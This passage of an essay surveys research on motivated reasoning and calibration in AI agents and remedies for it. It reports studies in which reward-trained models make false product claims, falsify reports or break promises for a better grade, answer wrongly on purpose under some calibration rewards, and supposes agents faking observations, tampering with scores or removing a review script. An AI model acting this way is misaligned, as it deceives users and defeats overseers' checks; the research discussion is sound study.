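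It is also unclear whether the model came to believe anything false. The risky option had a higher average payoff than the safe one in some questions and a lower one in others. A researcher could test the trained model by asking it to calculate the risky option's average payoff without giving advice. If a copy trained to be cautious consistently underestimated it, the training would have distorted a belief. If the copy calculated correctly and still argued for the safe option, the bias would be in its advice.

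### What a shopping assistant claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's beliefs and its claims separately. The model acted as an assistant in a simulated shop, where a customer wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or didn't cover it. The study compared Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying customers.

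After this training, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of the cases where its information didn't mention the feature, up from 20.9% before. It made the same claim in 67.9% of the cases where, according to its information, the product lacked the feature, up from 11.8%.

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

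index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would), and an index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model didn't become confused about the truth so much as stop being committed to reporting it.

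This looks like a change in what the model reports. When its own information indicated that the feature was missing, the model lacked the kind of justification that Kunda thought people need, but it made the claim anyway about two thirds of the time. However, the model has also learned to produce multiple-choice answers, and these may not match the information it uses when it recommends a product.

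### Confidence after reward training

Companies often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This does not encourage a model to express doubt, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a carefully reasoned correct answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested what this does to the confidence that a model states. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. One copy got the simple reward, and another got

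reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated probability of being correct.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 if it reports 70%, and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if it reports 100%. In general, a model that honestly reports a probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

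The table shows results on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: correct | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
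| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The simple reward made calibration worse on the other tasks but not on HotpotQA, where the error fell, apparently because the model got more answers right. An error of 0.37 is what we would expect from a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. The model was also overconfident before reward training. Rewarding calibration almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it on the other tasks, with little effect on accuracy.

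There is some evidence that the model trained with the simple reward had information that its stated confidence did not reflect. Given a random pair of HotpotQA answers, one correct and one incorrect, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying the correct one. But the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers ranked the correct one higher 72% of the time.

Damani and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether each answer was right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.10, but this is weak evidence that the model's activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because always predicting 63% would give an equally low error. The probe ranked the correct answer above an incorrect one only 55% of the time. On mathematics, unlike on HotpotQA, the probe ranked answers better than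 the word probabilities did, at 65% compared with only 52%.

A model's stated confidence may be partly a verbal habit. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models tend to use only a handful of values when they write their confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that such habits can limit later training, because a model that hardly ever outputs "40%" can rarely be rewarded for it. If a model gives "95%" before almost every answer, the number is weak evidence of what it believes.

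A poorly chosen calibration reward can also teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If Damani and colleagues had rewarded only calibration, the model with a 70% chance of being right would have received an average reward of −0.21 for giving its best answer and stating 70% confidence. It could have received a perfect 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models learn to do this under some rewards that combine accuracy with calibration, and gives conditions that rule it out.

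Even a well-designed combined reward may be hard to train on. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This is compatible with the work of Damani and colleagues, who proved which responses earn the most reward but not that training will easily find them. When Ma and colleagues trained accuracy and calibration separately, calibration improved and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary reward training.

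Rewards also affect whether a model answers. In *TruthRL* (2025), penalising a model for declining to answer led it to make more false claims, while rewarding it for declining made it decline too often. The best results came from giving it neither a penalty nor a reward for declining.

This overconfidence doesn't have to be wishful thinking. The simple reward doesn't favour confidence over doubt, and Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with it to state its confidence only when they tested it. The overconfidence would be closer to wishful thinking if the model had learned that people prefer confident answers, and then became more confident in whatever it had told them.

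### Answers that follow a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly just given, or a label marking one option as correct. They call a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and studied responses whose written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

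Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B were tested on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The models resisted the hints most in algebra and followed them most on common-sense questions, where answers are harder to check by calculation. This fits the earlier contrast between umbrellas and politics.

The researchers trained probes to predict which responses would be motivated. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes rated a random motivated case above a random other case 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the reasoning was complete, probes were better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the text, at telling whether a model had switched to the hinted answer or would have chosen it anyway.

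Another probe tried to identify the option the hint pointed to. When Qwen answered general knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, near the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint when it was about to answer. However, probes could also identify the hinted option when the model went on to reject it, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model believed the hint.

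An early prediction also doesn't prove that the model's answer was already settled. The probe could have learned to detect questions that are difficult for the model, since a hint is most likely to change its answers to those. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that researchers still need to find out which features their probes use and whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

Following an expert's hint can also be quite sensible. Suppose a model gives option A a 35% chance, option B 40%, and the other two options 25% between them. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and wrong equally often in each direction, then picks A. By Bayes' rule, the chance of A becomes

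(0.35 × 0.7) / (0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

The model should switch to the expert's answer. If its explanation leaves out the expert, the explanation is misleading, but the belief may be right. A researcher could test whether the model treats the expert's hint as evidence by telling it how reliable the expert is. An expert who is right only 25% of the time on four-option questions gives the model no information, so a model that treated the hint as evidence would ignore it.

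The most effective hint was the answer the model had supposedly already given. This is probably the clearest case of text written to justify an existing choice, because the model was instructed to explain its answer. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do without that instruction.

### Whether reasoning changes the decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a simple game where the agent moves around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent can see the whole grid, including its own position.

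The researchers used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated

gap = average value of the best move − average value of the chosen move,

with both averages taken over the agent's estimated beliefs. Suppose the agent gives a 70% chance to a position where moving right is worth 10 and moving left is worth 0, and a 30% chance to a position where these values are reversed. Moving right is then worth 7 and moving left is worth 3, so the gap for moving left is 4.

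Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Its moves fitted its beliefs better after reasoning, even though the estimates of those beliefs became vaguer. Probes identified its exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four moves.

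Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the agent partway through its reasoning and made it choose at once. In the median case, its choice stopped changing 49% of the way through, so about half of the reasoning came after the agent had in effect decided. Where the text later announced a decision, the choice had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

Changing the text could still change the decision, which suggests that the second half was not only a justification. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning copied from a different situation, it put a probability of about 60% to 67% on the move that the copied reasoning had led to. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent always switched if it had put a probability below 70% on the move it would otherwise have made, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability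 was at least 95%.

Motivated reasoning in people usually works by changing their beliefs, but this agent often changed its decision without changing its beliefs. In the decisions where the researchers also asked about the grid, its preferred move changed 682 times during its reasoning. At least one of its six answers about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). Okcu and colleagues also give three examples where the agent correctly reported a wall in front of it and walked into the wall anyway.

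### Repeating experiments on people

If language models have learned motivated reasoning from human writing, the situations that cause it in people might also cause it in models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on language models that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people agreed more with their party about an energy law when told they would have to justify their party affiliation.

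The researchers gave ten models the same information and questions, without assigning them a persona. The correlations between average human and model answers across the conditions of each experiment ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and the researchers judged none of them strong. Asking models to explain their answers or giving them demographic details didn't make them match people either.

Many of the models often declined to give an opinion, and only three answered often enough to be included in all four experiments. A model might also have different motives from a human voter, and so show a different pattern of bias.

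The result is evidence against the idea that models simply copy human motivated reasoning, but it is a poor test of Byrnes's premise. A warning about justifying one's party affiliation works on people who have a party and care what others think of it. Most of these models have probably been rewarded more for appearing neutral than for supporting a party.

### Whose interests a model reasons from

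Seth Herd, who used to research cognitive biases, expects AI agents built from language models to show some motivated reasoning, because they learn from text by people who reason this way. He expects less of it than in people, because he doesn't think the agents choose their thoughts, as people do, by roughly estimating how well each one will turn out for them. To the extent that reward has trained a model, he says, it is biased towards what "the process that trained it" favours, and the bias doesn't come from wishes of its own. He regards sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as its equivalent of human motivated reasoning.

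The results from Howe and Carroll fit this view well. One copy of the model produced arguments for caution and another produced arguments for risk, though the choice had no consequences for either copy. The only relevant difference between them was what the researchers had rewarded.

However, in Byrnes's picture a person's wishes also depend on past rewards, and the engineer who dreads finding a flaw presumably learned that dread. To tell a trained habit from something more like a desire, one would have to change what the model expects to be rewarded for. Its behavior would change if it wanted reward, but not if it were acting from habit.

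*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment on models from the development of OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave copies of each model opposite beliefs about how it would be graded. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. A version from early in reward training behaved much the same either way. A later version was much more willing to break a promise or falsify a report when it believed the grader rewarded only finishing the task. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time.

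The later version behaved as if it wanted a good grade, which is closer to having interests of its own than Herd's description suggests. Herd allowed that much heavier training might give a model goals. But the experiment measured the models' behavior, and a model can lie for a reward without believing the lie.

A test of Byrnes's premise would measure beliefs in the same way. One could lead one copy of the later version to expect that the grader prefers reports that a widget is sound, and another copy to expect the opposite. Each copy would choose which tests to read about and then, in an ungraded conversation, estimate how likely the widget is to fail. If the first copy gave a lower estimate, its wish for a good grade would have changed what it believed. Comparing the tests each copy chose would show whether this happened through its choice of evidence, as Byrnes expects.

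## Ways to keep a self-directing agent's beliefs accurate, and what they cost

Designers may want an agent to direct its own thinking but still have beliefs that follow the evidence. Two readers of Byrnes's post suggested ways to get both, one by changing how the agent scores its thoughts and the other by changing what it wants. Byrnes expects a capable agent to fix most of the problem itself by learning good habits. Another possible remedy, drawn from game-playing programs, is to train an opponent that gains from finding the agent's mistakes.

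### Scoring imagined failures differently

Charlie Steiner, who had commented on drafts of the post, doubted that the bias was fundamental. Even if an agent thinks in steps and judges each step as it goes, he argued, the bias follows only if the agent can't adjust its judgments to the context or can't run one line of thought inside another. People can't change much about how they judge a thought, and they are poor at simulating hypothetical thoughts, perhaps because predators killed those who got completely lost in one. An AI might be able to adjust how it judges thoughts, and it could run a whole simulation without losing track of the real world.

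In the earlier illustration, "the widget fails" scored −5 and "finding flaws helps later" scored +3, so the engineer dropped the search. Suppose an AI engineer's evaluator multiplies the −5 by a number w whenever the AI is looking for faults. The total is then 3 − 5w, which is positive when w is below 0.6, so discounting imagined failures by a little over 40% would be enough to keep the search going.

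This would stop an unpleasant ending from discouraging the thoughts that lead to it. But the engineer also dreads things that would really happen if she found a flaw, such as embarrassment and extra work. An evaluator should count those drawbacks in any context, along with the benefit of finding the flaw before a customer does. Steiner's change therefore helps more with the unpleasantness of picturing a broken widget than with that of discovering one.

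Byrnes's "current low-confidence guess" was that the idea wouldn't work. He thinks that in brains, planning and brainstorming use the same kind of query to search the same store of knowledge, and the same evaluators judge the results. An AI could separate the two only if they are different activities, and he suspects that thinkers often mix them in complicated ways and need to do so.

For example, the engineer might think, "If I make the bracket thinner it could crack, but I'd save money on the motor." This thought combines a plan with a possible failure. If the saving scores +2 and the crack −5, the total is −3 and she rejects the plan. An evaluator in fault-finding mode that gave the crack a weight of zero would score the same thought at +2 and might approve it. Byrnes doubts that programmers could write a rule that handles such mixtures, though a flexible set of learned habits could.

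An agent also has to weigh planning against fault-finding on a single scale, as Byrnes pointed out earlier. Discounting imagined failures makes fault-finding more bearable once the agent has begun, but it still needs a way to decide when to begin. If it rates another hour of design work at +4 and an hour of fault-finding at +3, it will keep designing, even if the fault-finding is worth more.

If Steiner's idea did work, Byrnes expects the result would be almost the same as an AI with learned habits for managing its thoughts. He considers these habits a good enough remedy, though imperfect and "somewhat theoretically unsatisfying". He stresses that he isn't very confident of any of this. There might still be a practical difference, because designers can build in a discount on imagined failures from the start, whereas an agent needs feedback to learn a habit.

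Another reader suggested separating the value of a thought from the value of continuing to think. The agent would estimate how much better off more thinking would make it, relative to the effort, and use that estimate to direct its attention. The engineer's stress test would then score 41, its worth to her, however horrible the failures she had to picture. This answers Byrnes's point about a single currency, since the agent can use the same estimate to compare fault-finding with design work. But the agent would still have to learn to make the estimate, and where feedback is poor, it could be as wrong as the agent's current valuations of thoughts.

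*Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* includes a blunter fix, which its proposer called an "ugly hack". Evolution could have made "there might be a lion" scarier than "there is a lion", so that looking always brings some relief. If uncertainty scores −6 and a visible lion scores −5, even the worst news is an improvement of 1. The drawback is that any answer that ends the uncertainty brings relief, even a wrong one. An engineer who hated not knowing why her bracket cracked might settle on the first explanation she thought of.

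### Wanting only to forecast well

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, suggested giving the AI only one drive apart from learning to predict its data, as language models do in pretraining. That drive would be to do well in comprehensive forecasting tournaments or prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Alternatively, designers could identify the habits of reasoning that lead to good forecasts, train programs to recognise them, and reward the AI for reasoning that way. They could test a set of habits by requiring an AI to follow them while training it to argue for something false. Better habits would make this harder.

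An engineer who wanted only an accurate forecast would have no reason to prefer a sound widget to a flawed one. In Kunda's terms, she would have an accuracy goal but no directional goal, so she would gain nothing from a biased search for reassurance.

Byrnes thought an AI could become very capable without any such remedy, since people invent things and found companies while holding confidently wrong opinions about religion or politics. Developers might therefore build powerful AI without solving the problem. He considered it less critical than giving an AI good aims, but thought an AI that sincerely wanted a great future could still do something catastrophic by accident if it had some wishful thinking and confirmation bias.

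He then called the forecasting drive "a perfectly good idea" and thought tournaments might be a little better than markets. But he wouldn't want the drive to be the only motivation in the kind of agent he expects. He thought the proposal about reasoning habits was partly redundant, because the thought evaluator of an agent trained on forecasting should learn to recognise good habits of reasoning anyway, and the part that produces thoughts will learn to use them. He allowed that the proposal might add something for other kinds of AI.

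Adding other motives brings the directional goals back. Suppose an agent can choose which probability q to state for a sound widget, and its honest estimate is p. It loses λ(q − c)² for inaccuracy, where c is 1 if the widget turns out sound and 0 if it doesn't, and it gains b × q because it likes saying that the widget is sound. Its average reward is

b × q − λ × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)],

which is highest when

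q = p + b / (2λ).

With b = 0.2 and λ = 1, the agent overstates the probability by 0.1. Making accuracy ten times as important (λ = 10) cuts this error to 0.01, but no finite λ removes it. The formula applies to probabilities the agent can choose, such as those it reports. If prediction errors alone train its world model, as Byrnes proposes, its other motives could affect its beliefs only through its choice of evidence.

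Even an agent that only wants to be accurate has a motive for choosing some questions over others. Under the same squared penalty with λ = 1, an honest forecaster who gives an event probability p loses p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a 99% likely event. A forecaster who can choose her questions can therefore improve her average by avoiding the uncertain ones. BenRoesch concedes on the Effective Altruism Forum that tournament scoring gives imperfect incentives about question selection in some edge cases, though he thinks low participation is a much bigger obstacle to accuracy. Making tournaments "comprehensive", to use Shulman's word, may solve the problem there, because organisers can make every entrant answer every question. They can't do this for original science, where scientists have to come up with questions nobody has listed.

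A forecaster that can act on the world can also make the world easier to forecast. If a widget has a 30% chance of failing, an honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.21. By removing a screw so that the widget is 99% certain to fail, the forecaster can reduce that error to about 0.01, but it has then ruined a widget that would probably have worked.

### Dark rooms, televisions and the delusion box

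A general version of this problem arises in theories of the brain in which creatures act to make their sensations predictable. It seems that such a creature should find a dark room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* that surprise depends on what the creature expects. An animal that by nature expects food and movement will find an empty dark room surprising, so it will leave.

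The surprise of an event with probability p can be measured as −log₂ p bits. To use invented numbers, someone who has just switched off the light might give continued darkness a probability of 0.99, which makes its surprise about 0.01 bits. But if the animal was 95% sure of eating within the hour and doesn't eat, that adds about 4.3 bits. The answer works well for animals. In an agent that was supposed to want only accuracy, however, those expectations of food and movement would act as desires, which the designers had tried to leave out.

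Rewarding an agent for surprise, so that it seeks out whatever it predicts badly, causes the opposite problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 games and other simulated environments. In one test they put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent can never learn to predict a random channel, so the television stays rewarding. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably when trained for long enough.

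Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, proposed rewarding the agent for improving its predictions. The table compares the three rewards, using invented values for the agent's average squared error in predicting a yes-or-no event.

| Where the agent spends its time | Error at first | Error after practice | Reward for accuracy | Reward for surprise | Reward for improvement |
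|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | Highest | None | None |
| Random television | 0.25 | 0.25 | Lowest | Highest, permanently | None |
| Bench for testing brackets | 0.25 | 0.05 | Rises with practice | Falls with practice | 0.20 in total |

Only the reward for improvement sends the agent to the test bench, and it also gives the agent a reason to move on once it has nothing more to learn there. But this reward also biases the agent towards subjects where progress comes quickly. A scientist whose theory predicts badly for ten years before it works would receive no reward in that time, and might get more by learning trivial facts that are easy to learn. An agent that controls its own memory could also forget something and collect the reward for learning it again, unless the designers prevented it.

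The most direct way to get pleasant evidence is to fake it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. They consider ideal agents with unlimited computing power. A reward-seeking agent would use the box because it could feed itself the signal for maximum reward. A goal-seeking agent would use it too, if all it needs is an observation that the goal is complete. So would an agent that seeks correct predictions, since a signal it has programmed itself is easy to predict.

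This last agent is worryingly similar to one that wants only good forecasts. It may have no false beliefs and may even know that it is using the box, but its world model stops learning about the world outside. Shulman's version is less vulnerable to this because a tournament organiser decides what happened and scores the forecasts. This protection fails if the agent can tamper with the score before receiving it.

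Ring and Orseau's remaining agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, so it has no lasting reason to use the box. Suppose it has four equally likely explanations for a cracked bracket. A real test that eliminates two of them would give it one bit of information. The box would give it none, because it would display whatever the agent had programmed, which the agent could have predicted under all four explanations.

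That result assumes a world without chance. If the agent looks for observations that it thought improbable, a random television will attract it just as it attracted the surprise-seeking agents. Measuring how much an observation should change the agent's beliefs, as the Scientist AI does, avoids this, because random channels don't favour any explanation over another. The drawback of knowledge-seeking is that it makes the agent less useful. The agent would destroy a workshop full of good widgets if their fragments were informative, and somebody else would have to supply the reasons not to.

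### Habits that make checking attractive

Byrnes's main remedy is to add habits that counteract the bias, without changing the agent's desires. *Valence & Beliefs* divides this remedy into two parts. The first is to make the prospect of being wrong less unpleasant, for instance by not treating one's opinions as part of one's identity, or by planning how one would cope if a cherished belief were false. The second is to make checking for errors attractive, by imagining its benefits, spending time with people who admire it, and thinking of oneself as someone who always asks why a plan might fail.

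In the additive model, the first ingredient might raise the score of "the widget fails" from −5 to −2, which brings the total for searching for flaws to −2 + 3 = +1. The second adds a new positive term, like the +4 that led the engineer to search in the earlier example. Either ingredient can keep a search going without a new kind of evaluator.

Byrnes suggests, half-jokingly, that people who want AGIs with accurate beliefs should enrol them in classes at CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, and have them read *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef's book about wanting to see things as they are. He told Shulman that designers might adjust the thought evaluator to make the AI excited about the book, much as a person is excited by a recommendation from someone they admire. But he thinks this may be unnecessary, since a smart enough AI would sign itself up for the classes or work out the lessons on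 its own.

People's experience is not very encouraging. Byrnes himself says that nearly everyone wants accurate beliefs, but motivated reasoning is common. Seth Herd, who used to research cognitive biases, thinks most people don't try hard to correct it because agreeing with friends and family serves them better. Spending ten more minutes on the evidence against a political opinion is usually a waste of time for someone whose vote won't change the result. An AGI that understood why accurate beliefs are useful might likewise decide not to check any belief whose accuracy seemed unlikely to affect its plans.

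Habits also need feedback, which can be very slow to arrive. In *Highlights From The Comments*, a commenter called KJZ says that a sore foot corrects a person's walk almost instantly and a trip to lion country goes wrong within hours, but the tax office may take years to act. In politics, the consequences are so spread out that KJZ suspects people are right about difficult policies only because the thinking involved is useful for something else.

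Even prompt feedback can be too noisy to learn much from. Suppose that looking for flaws raises the engineer's success rate from 70% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary statistical test, she would need about 1,250 widgets made while looking for flaws and 1,250 made without. At one widget a week, that would take 48 years. An AGI could run a thousand copies and pool their experience, cutting the time to two and a half weeks. Copies don't help with a question that has no result to learn from, such as whether a new theory deserves another decade of work.

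For such questions, the agent has to carry over habits from areas with better feedback. People often fail to do this, as when a voter who checks his bag for an umbrella every morning doesn't check his views on tariffs as carefully. Experience can also teach the opposite habit, because avoiding information sometimes works. Another commenter in the same collection points out that you may escape a neighbour's lecture by refusing to meet his eye, though you can't escape a lion by refusing to look at it.

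Another difficulty is that the agent must notice when a habit applies. If the engineer resolves to look hardest for flaws in the designs she is most attached to, she must first notice her attachment, and that thought may be unpleasant too. Herd recommends learning to enjoy being wrong. Another reader replied that someone who takes pride in this can overestimate how much they enjoy it, and is likely to find out when it matters most. The engineer might also get her +4 for being the sort of person who looks for flaws when she has only started looking, then stop after finding two trivial ones.

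A habit that fails only in important cases may be nearly useless. For example, suppose bias would cause 1 unit of harm in each of 95 decisions and 1,000 units in each of five others. A habit that prevents bias in only the 95 smaller decisions would prevent 95 of the 5,095 units of harm, or less than 2%.

The agent can also discover a bias from its results, even when introspection misses it. Suppose the engineer said she was 90% sure that each of 50 designs would work, and only 35 did. If her estimates were accurate and the designs independent, results that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 times. She can learn from this that she is overconfident without knowing why. But she has to write down every forecast beforehand and count every failure, and the big theoretical questions may not have any results to count.

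Adding more checks helps only if they fail independently. Three independent checks that each catch half of the remaining errors will together miss one error in eight. If the same wish can switch off all three, they will miss any error that serves that wish. This seems to be the main reason to doubt that a "giant suite" of habits would be enough by itself, since one evaluator decides whether to use any of them.

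Worry might provide the motivation that habits don't, but readers disagreed about how much worry an agent would need. One reader argued that people search thoroughly only when their fear of fooling themselves is close to unbearable, and that with slightly less fear they give up too soon. Byrnes replied that he feels very slightly anxious about publishing something embarrassing, and that this anxiety probably improves his work.

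### How AlphaStar could learn to look for bad news

One commenter asked how AlphaStar got over the fear of looking at hidden parts of the map. A StarCraft II player sees enemy units only when the player's own units can see them, and has to seek out information about the rest. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training AlphaStar to win as often as possible. AlphaStar's reward depended on the result of a game that lasted about ten minutes and took thousands of actions, so the agent got no reward for feeling safe during the game.

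Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy is preparing a surprise attack in 30% of games. A player who never prepares wins 20% of those games and 70% of the others, or 55% overall. A player who always prepares wins 60% of the games with an attack and 50% of the others, or 53% overall. A scout lets the player prepare only when necessary, which raises the win rate to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 70% = 67%. If sending the scout lowers the win rate by two percentage points, the player still wins 65% of games. Finding an army is bad news, because it lowers the player's chances from 65% to 58%, but training on wins should still favour sending the scout.

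AlphaStar also learned from people. It began by imitating human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, Vinyals and colleagues then penalised it for straying from that style of play. It probably learned some of its scouting from the human players, who already knew that scouting was worthwhile. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says that without such prior knowledge, it would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies.

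Another detail of the training is more relevant to motivated reasoning. AlphaStar's critic, the component that estimated its chances of winning, could see the opponent's side of the game as well as AlphaStar's own. Only the critic had this view, and only during training. In a small-scale test against fixed opponents, agents with such a critic won 82% of their games on average, while agents whose critic saw only the player's view won 22%.

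The researchers did this to reduce the noise in AlphaStar's learning, but it also prevents AlphaStar from getting a better score from the critic by not looking. Suppose an enemy army is approaching and AlphaStar has a 40% chance of winning, but the chance looks like 60% from what AlphaStar has seen. A critic with the same limited view would lower its estimate by 20 points when AlphaStar looked. If the critic were accurate, rises on other occasions would balance such drops, but AlphaStar would need many games to learn this. A critic that sees everything estimates 40% before and after the look, and its estimate rises if AlphaStar then prepares for the attack.

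Designers could train an AGI scientist in a similar way on problems they have already solved. They would tell the critic that the bracket was too weak, so the agent couldn't earn a better score by avoiding the test that shows it. Nobody can provide such a critic for an open question in science, but the agent might apply what it learned from the solved problems.

Training for long-run reward didn't make AlphaStar equally good at everything. An early version checked for particular enemy buildings, but observers thought scouting was one of its weaker skills. One suggested that it couldn't adapt its plans to what it found. If so, scouting wouldn't have helped it make better decisions, and its failure to scout wasn't a sign of fear.

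### An opponent that gains from finding flaws

Companies often have a separate "red team" attack a plan. Byrnes explains that the members of this team want the plan to fail, so the thought of a flaw in it has positive valence for them, even though the same thought repels the engineer.

The brain may already contain something like a red team. A commenter in *Highlights From The Comments* thinks that the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in vision, helps direct attention within a scene and is rewarded for noticing anything scary or exciting. Spotting a lion would therefore be rewarded in that region, even though the lion is bad for the person. Deciding whether to open an email involves other regions, which the commenter thinks follow the ordinary reward for things going well. On this account, the built-in red team helps people notice lions but doesn't help them open tax letters.

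AlphaStar's designers at DeepMind found that "playing to win is insufficient", so they deliberately added "exploiter" agents to the group that trained together. Some exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find weaknesses that the main agents then had to fix. Others looked for weaknesses in the whole group. In a simplified version of the training, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding the first kind of exploiter raised this to 1,693, and adding both kinds raised it to 1,824. On the usual scale for such ratings, that 284-point gain means winning about 84% of games against the weaker version.

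The method mostly required extra hardware. Vinyals and colleagues trained three main agents and nine exploiters for 44 days, with 32 specialised processors for each of the twelve. Three quarters of the processors therefore went to the exploiters, whose purpose was to find faults in other agents.

The game decides who has won, so an exploiter can't succeed by inventing a weakness. A critic of a widget design can, if it gets its reward for sounding convincing. Suppose it produces a convincing objection 95% of the time when the design has a serious flaw, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The engineer starts with a 30% chance of a flaw. If she hears an objection, she should raise this only to

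(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60) ≈ 40%.

If the critic finds nothing to say, she should lower her estimate to about 5%, which is more reassuring than the 8.7% she got when the bracket passed the stress test. Because the critic is eager to complain, its silence is stronger evidence than its complaints. She can get more from the complaints by testing them. If the critic predicts that the bracket will crack at a particular load, she can apply that load. The critic's bias then affects only which tests she runs, not their results.

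The engineer could misjudge how often the critic objects to sound designs, and a critic built from the same model as the agent may overlook the same things. A more serious problem for a self-directing agent is who controls the critic. AlphaStar's main agents couldn't refuse to play the exploiters. But if an agent can decide when to consult its critic, how long to let it work and whether to believe it, the agent can avoid the critic as easily as the engineer avoids her afternoon of fault-finding. If the designers make those decisions instead, they limit the agent's control over its own thinking, though perhaps only a little. Byrnes would have to show that this small loss is enough to prevent original science.

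Herd has described how such a fixed check might work in an agent built from a language model. A script would prompt the model, or possibly a separate copy of it, to judge whether a decision was important enough to review. If it was, further prompts would make the agent look for evidence against its conclusion. He notes that a person has to care enough to keep up such a habit, but a programmer can make the script run automatically. The review wouldn't remove all bias, because the agent would have to correct for the one-sided evidence it had already gathered, and nobody knows by how much. It would also take enough computing that Herd would use it only for important answers. He isn't sure whether a more capable agent would keep the script as a valued part of itself or remove it as a restriction.

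Another reader asked what would happen if developers then trained the whole system on its results. If the review hurt performance, training would work against it, and if it helped, the model should learn to do something similar without a script. Herd doubted that developers would train the whole system, because long tasks make that expensive. He expected them to train the parts separately, which would leave the review in place.
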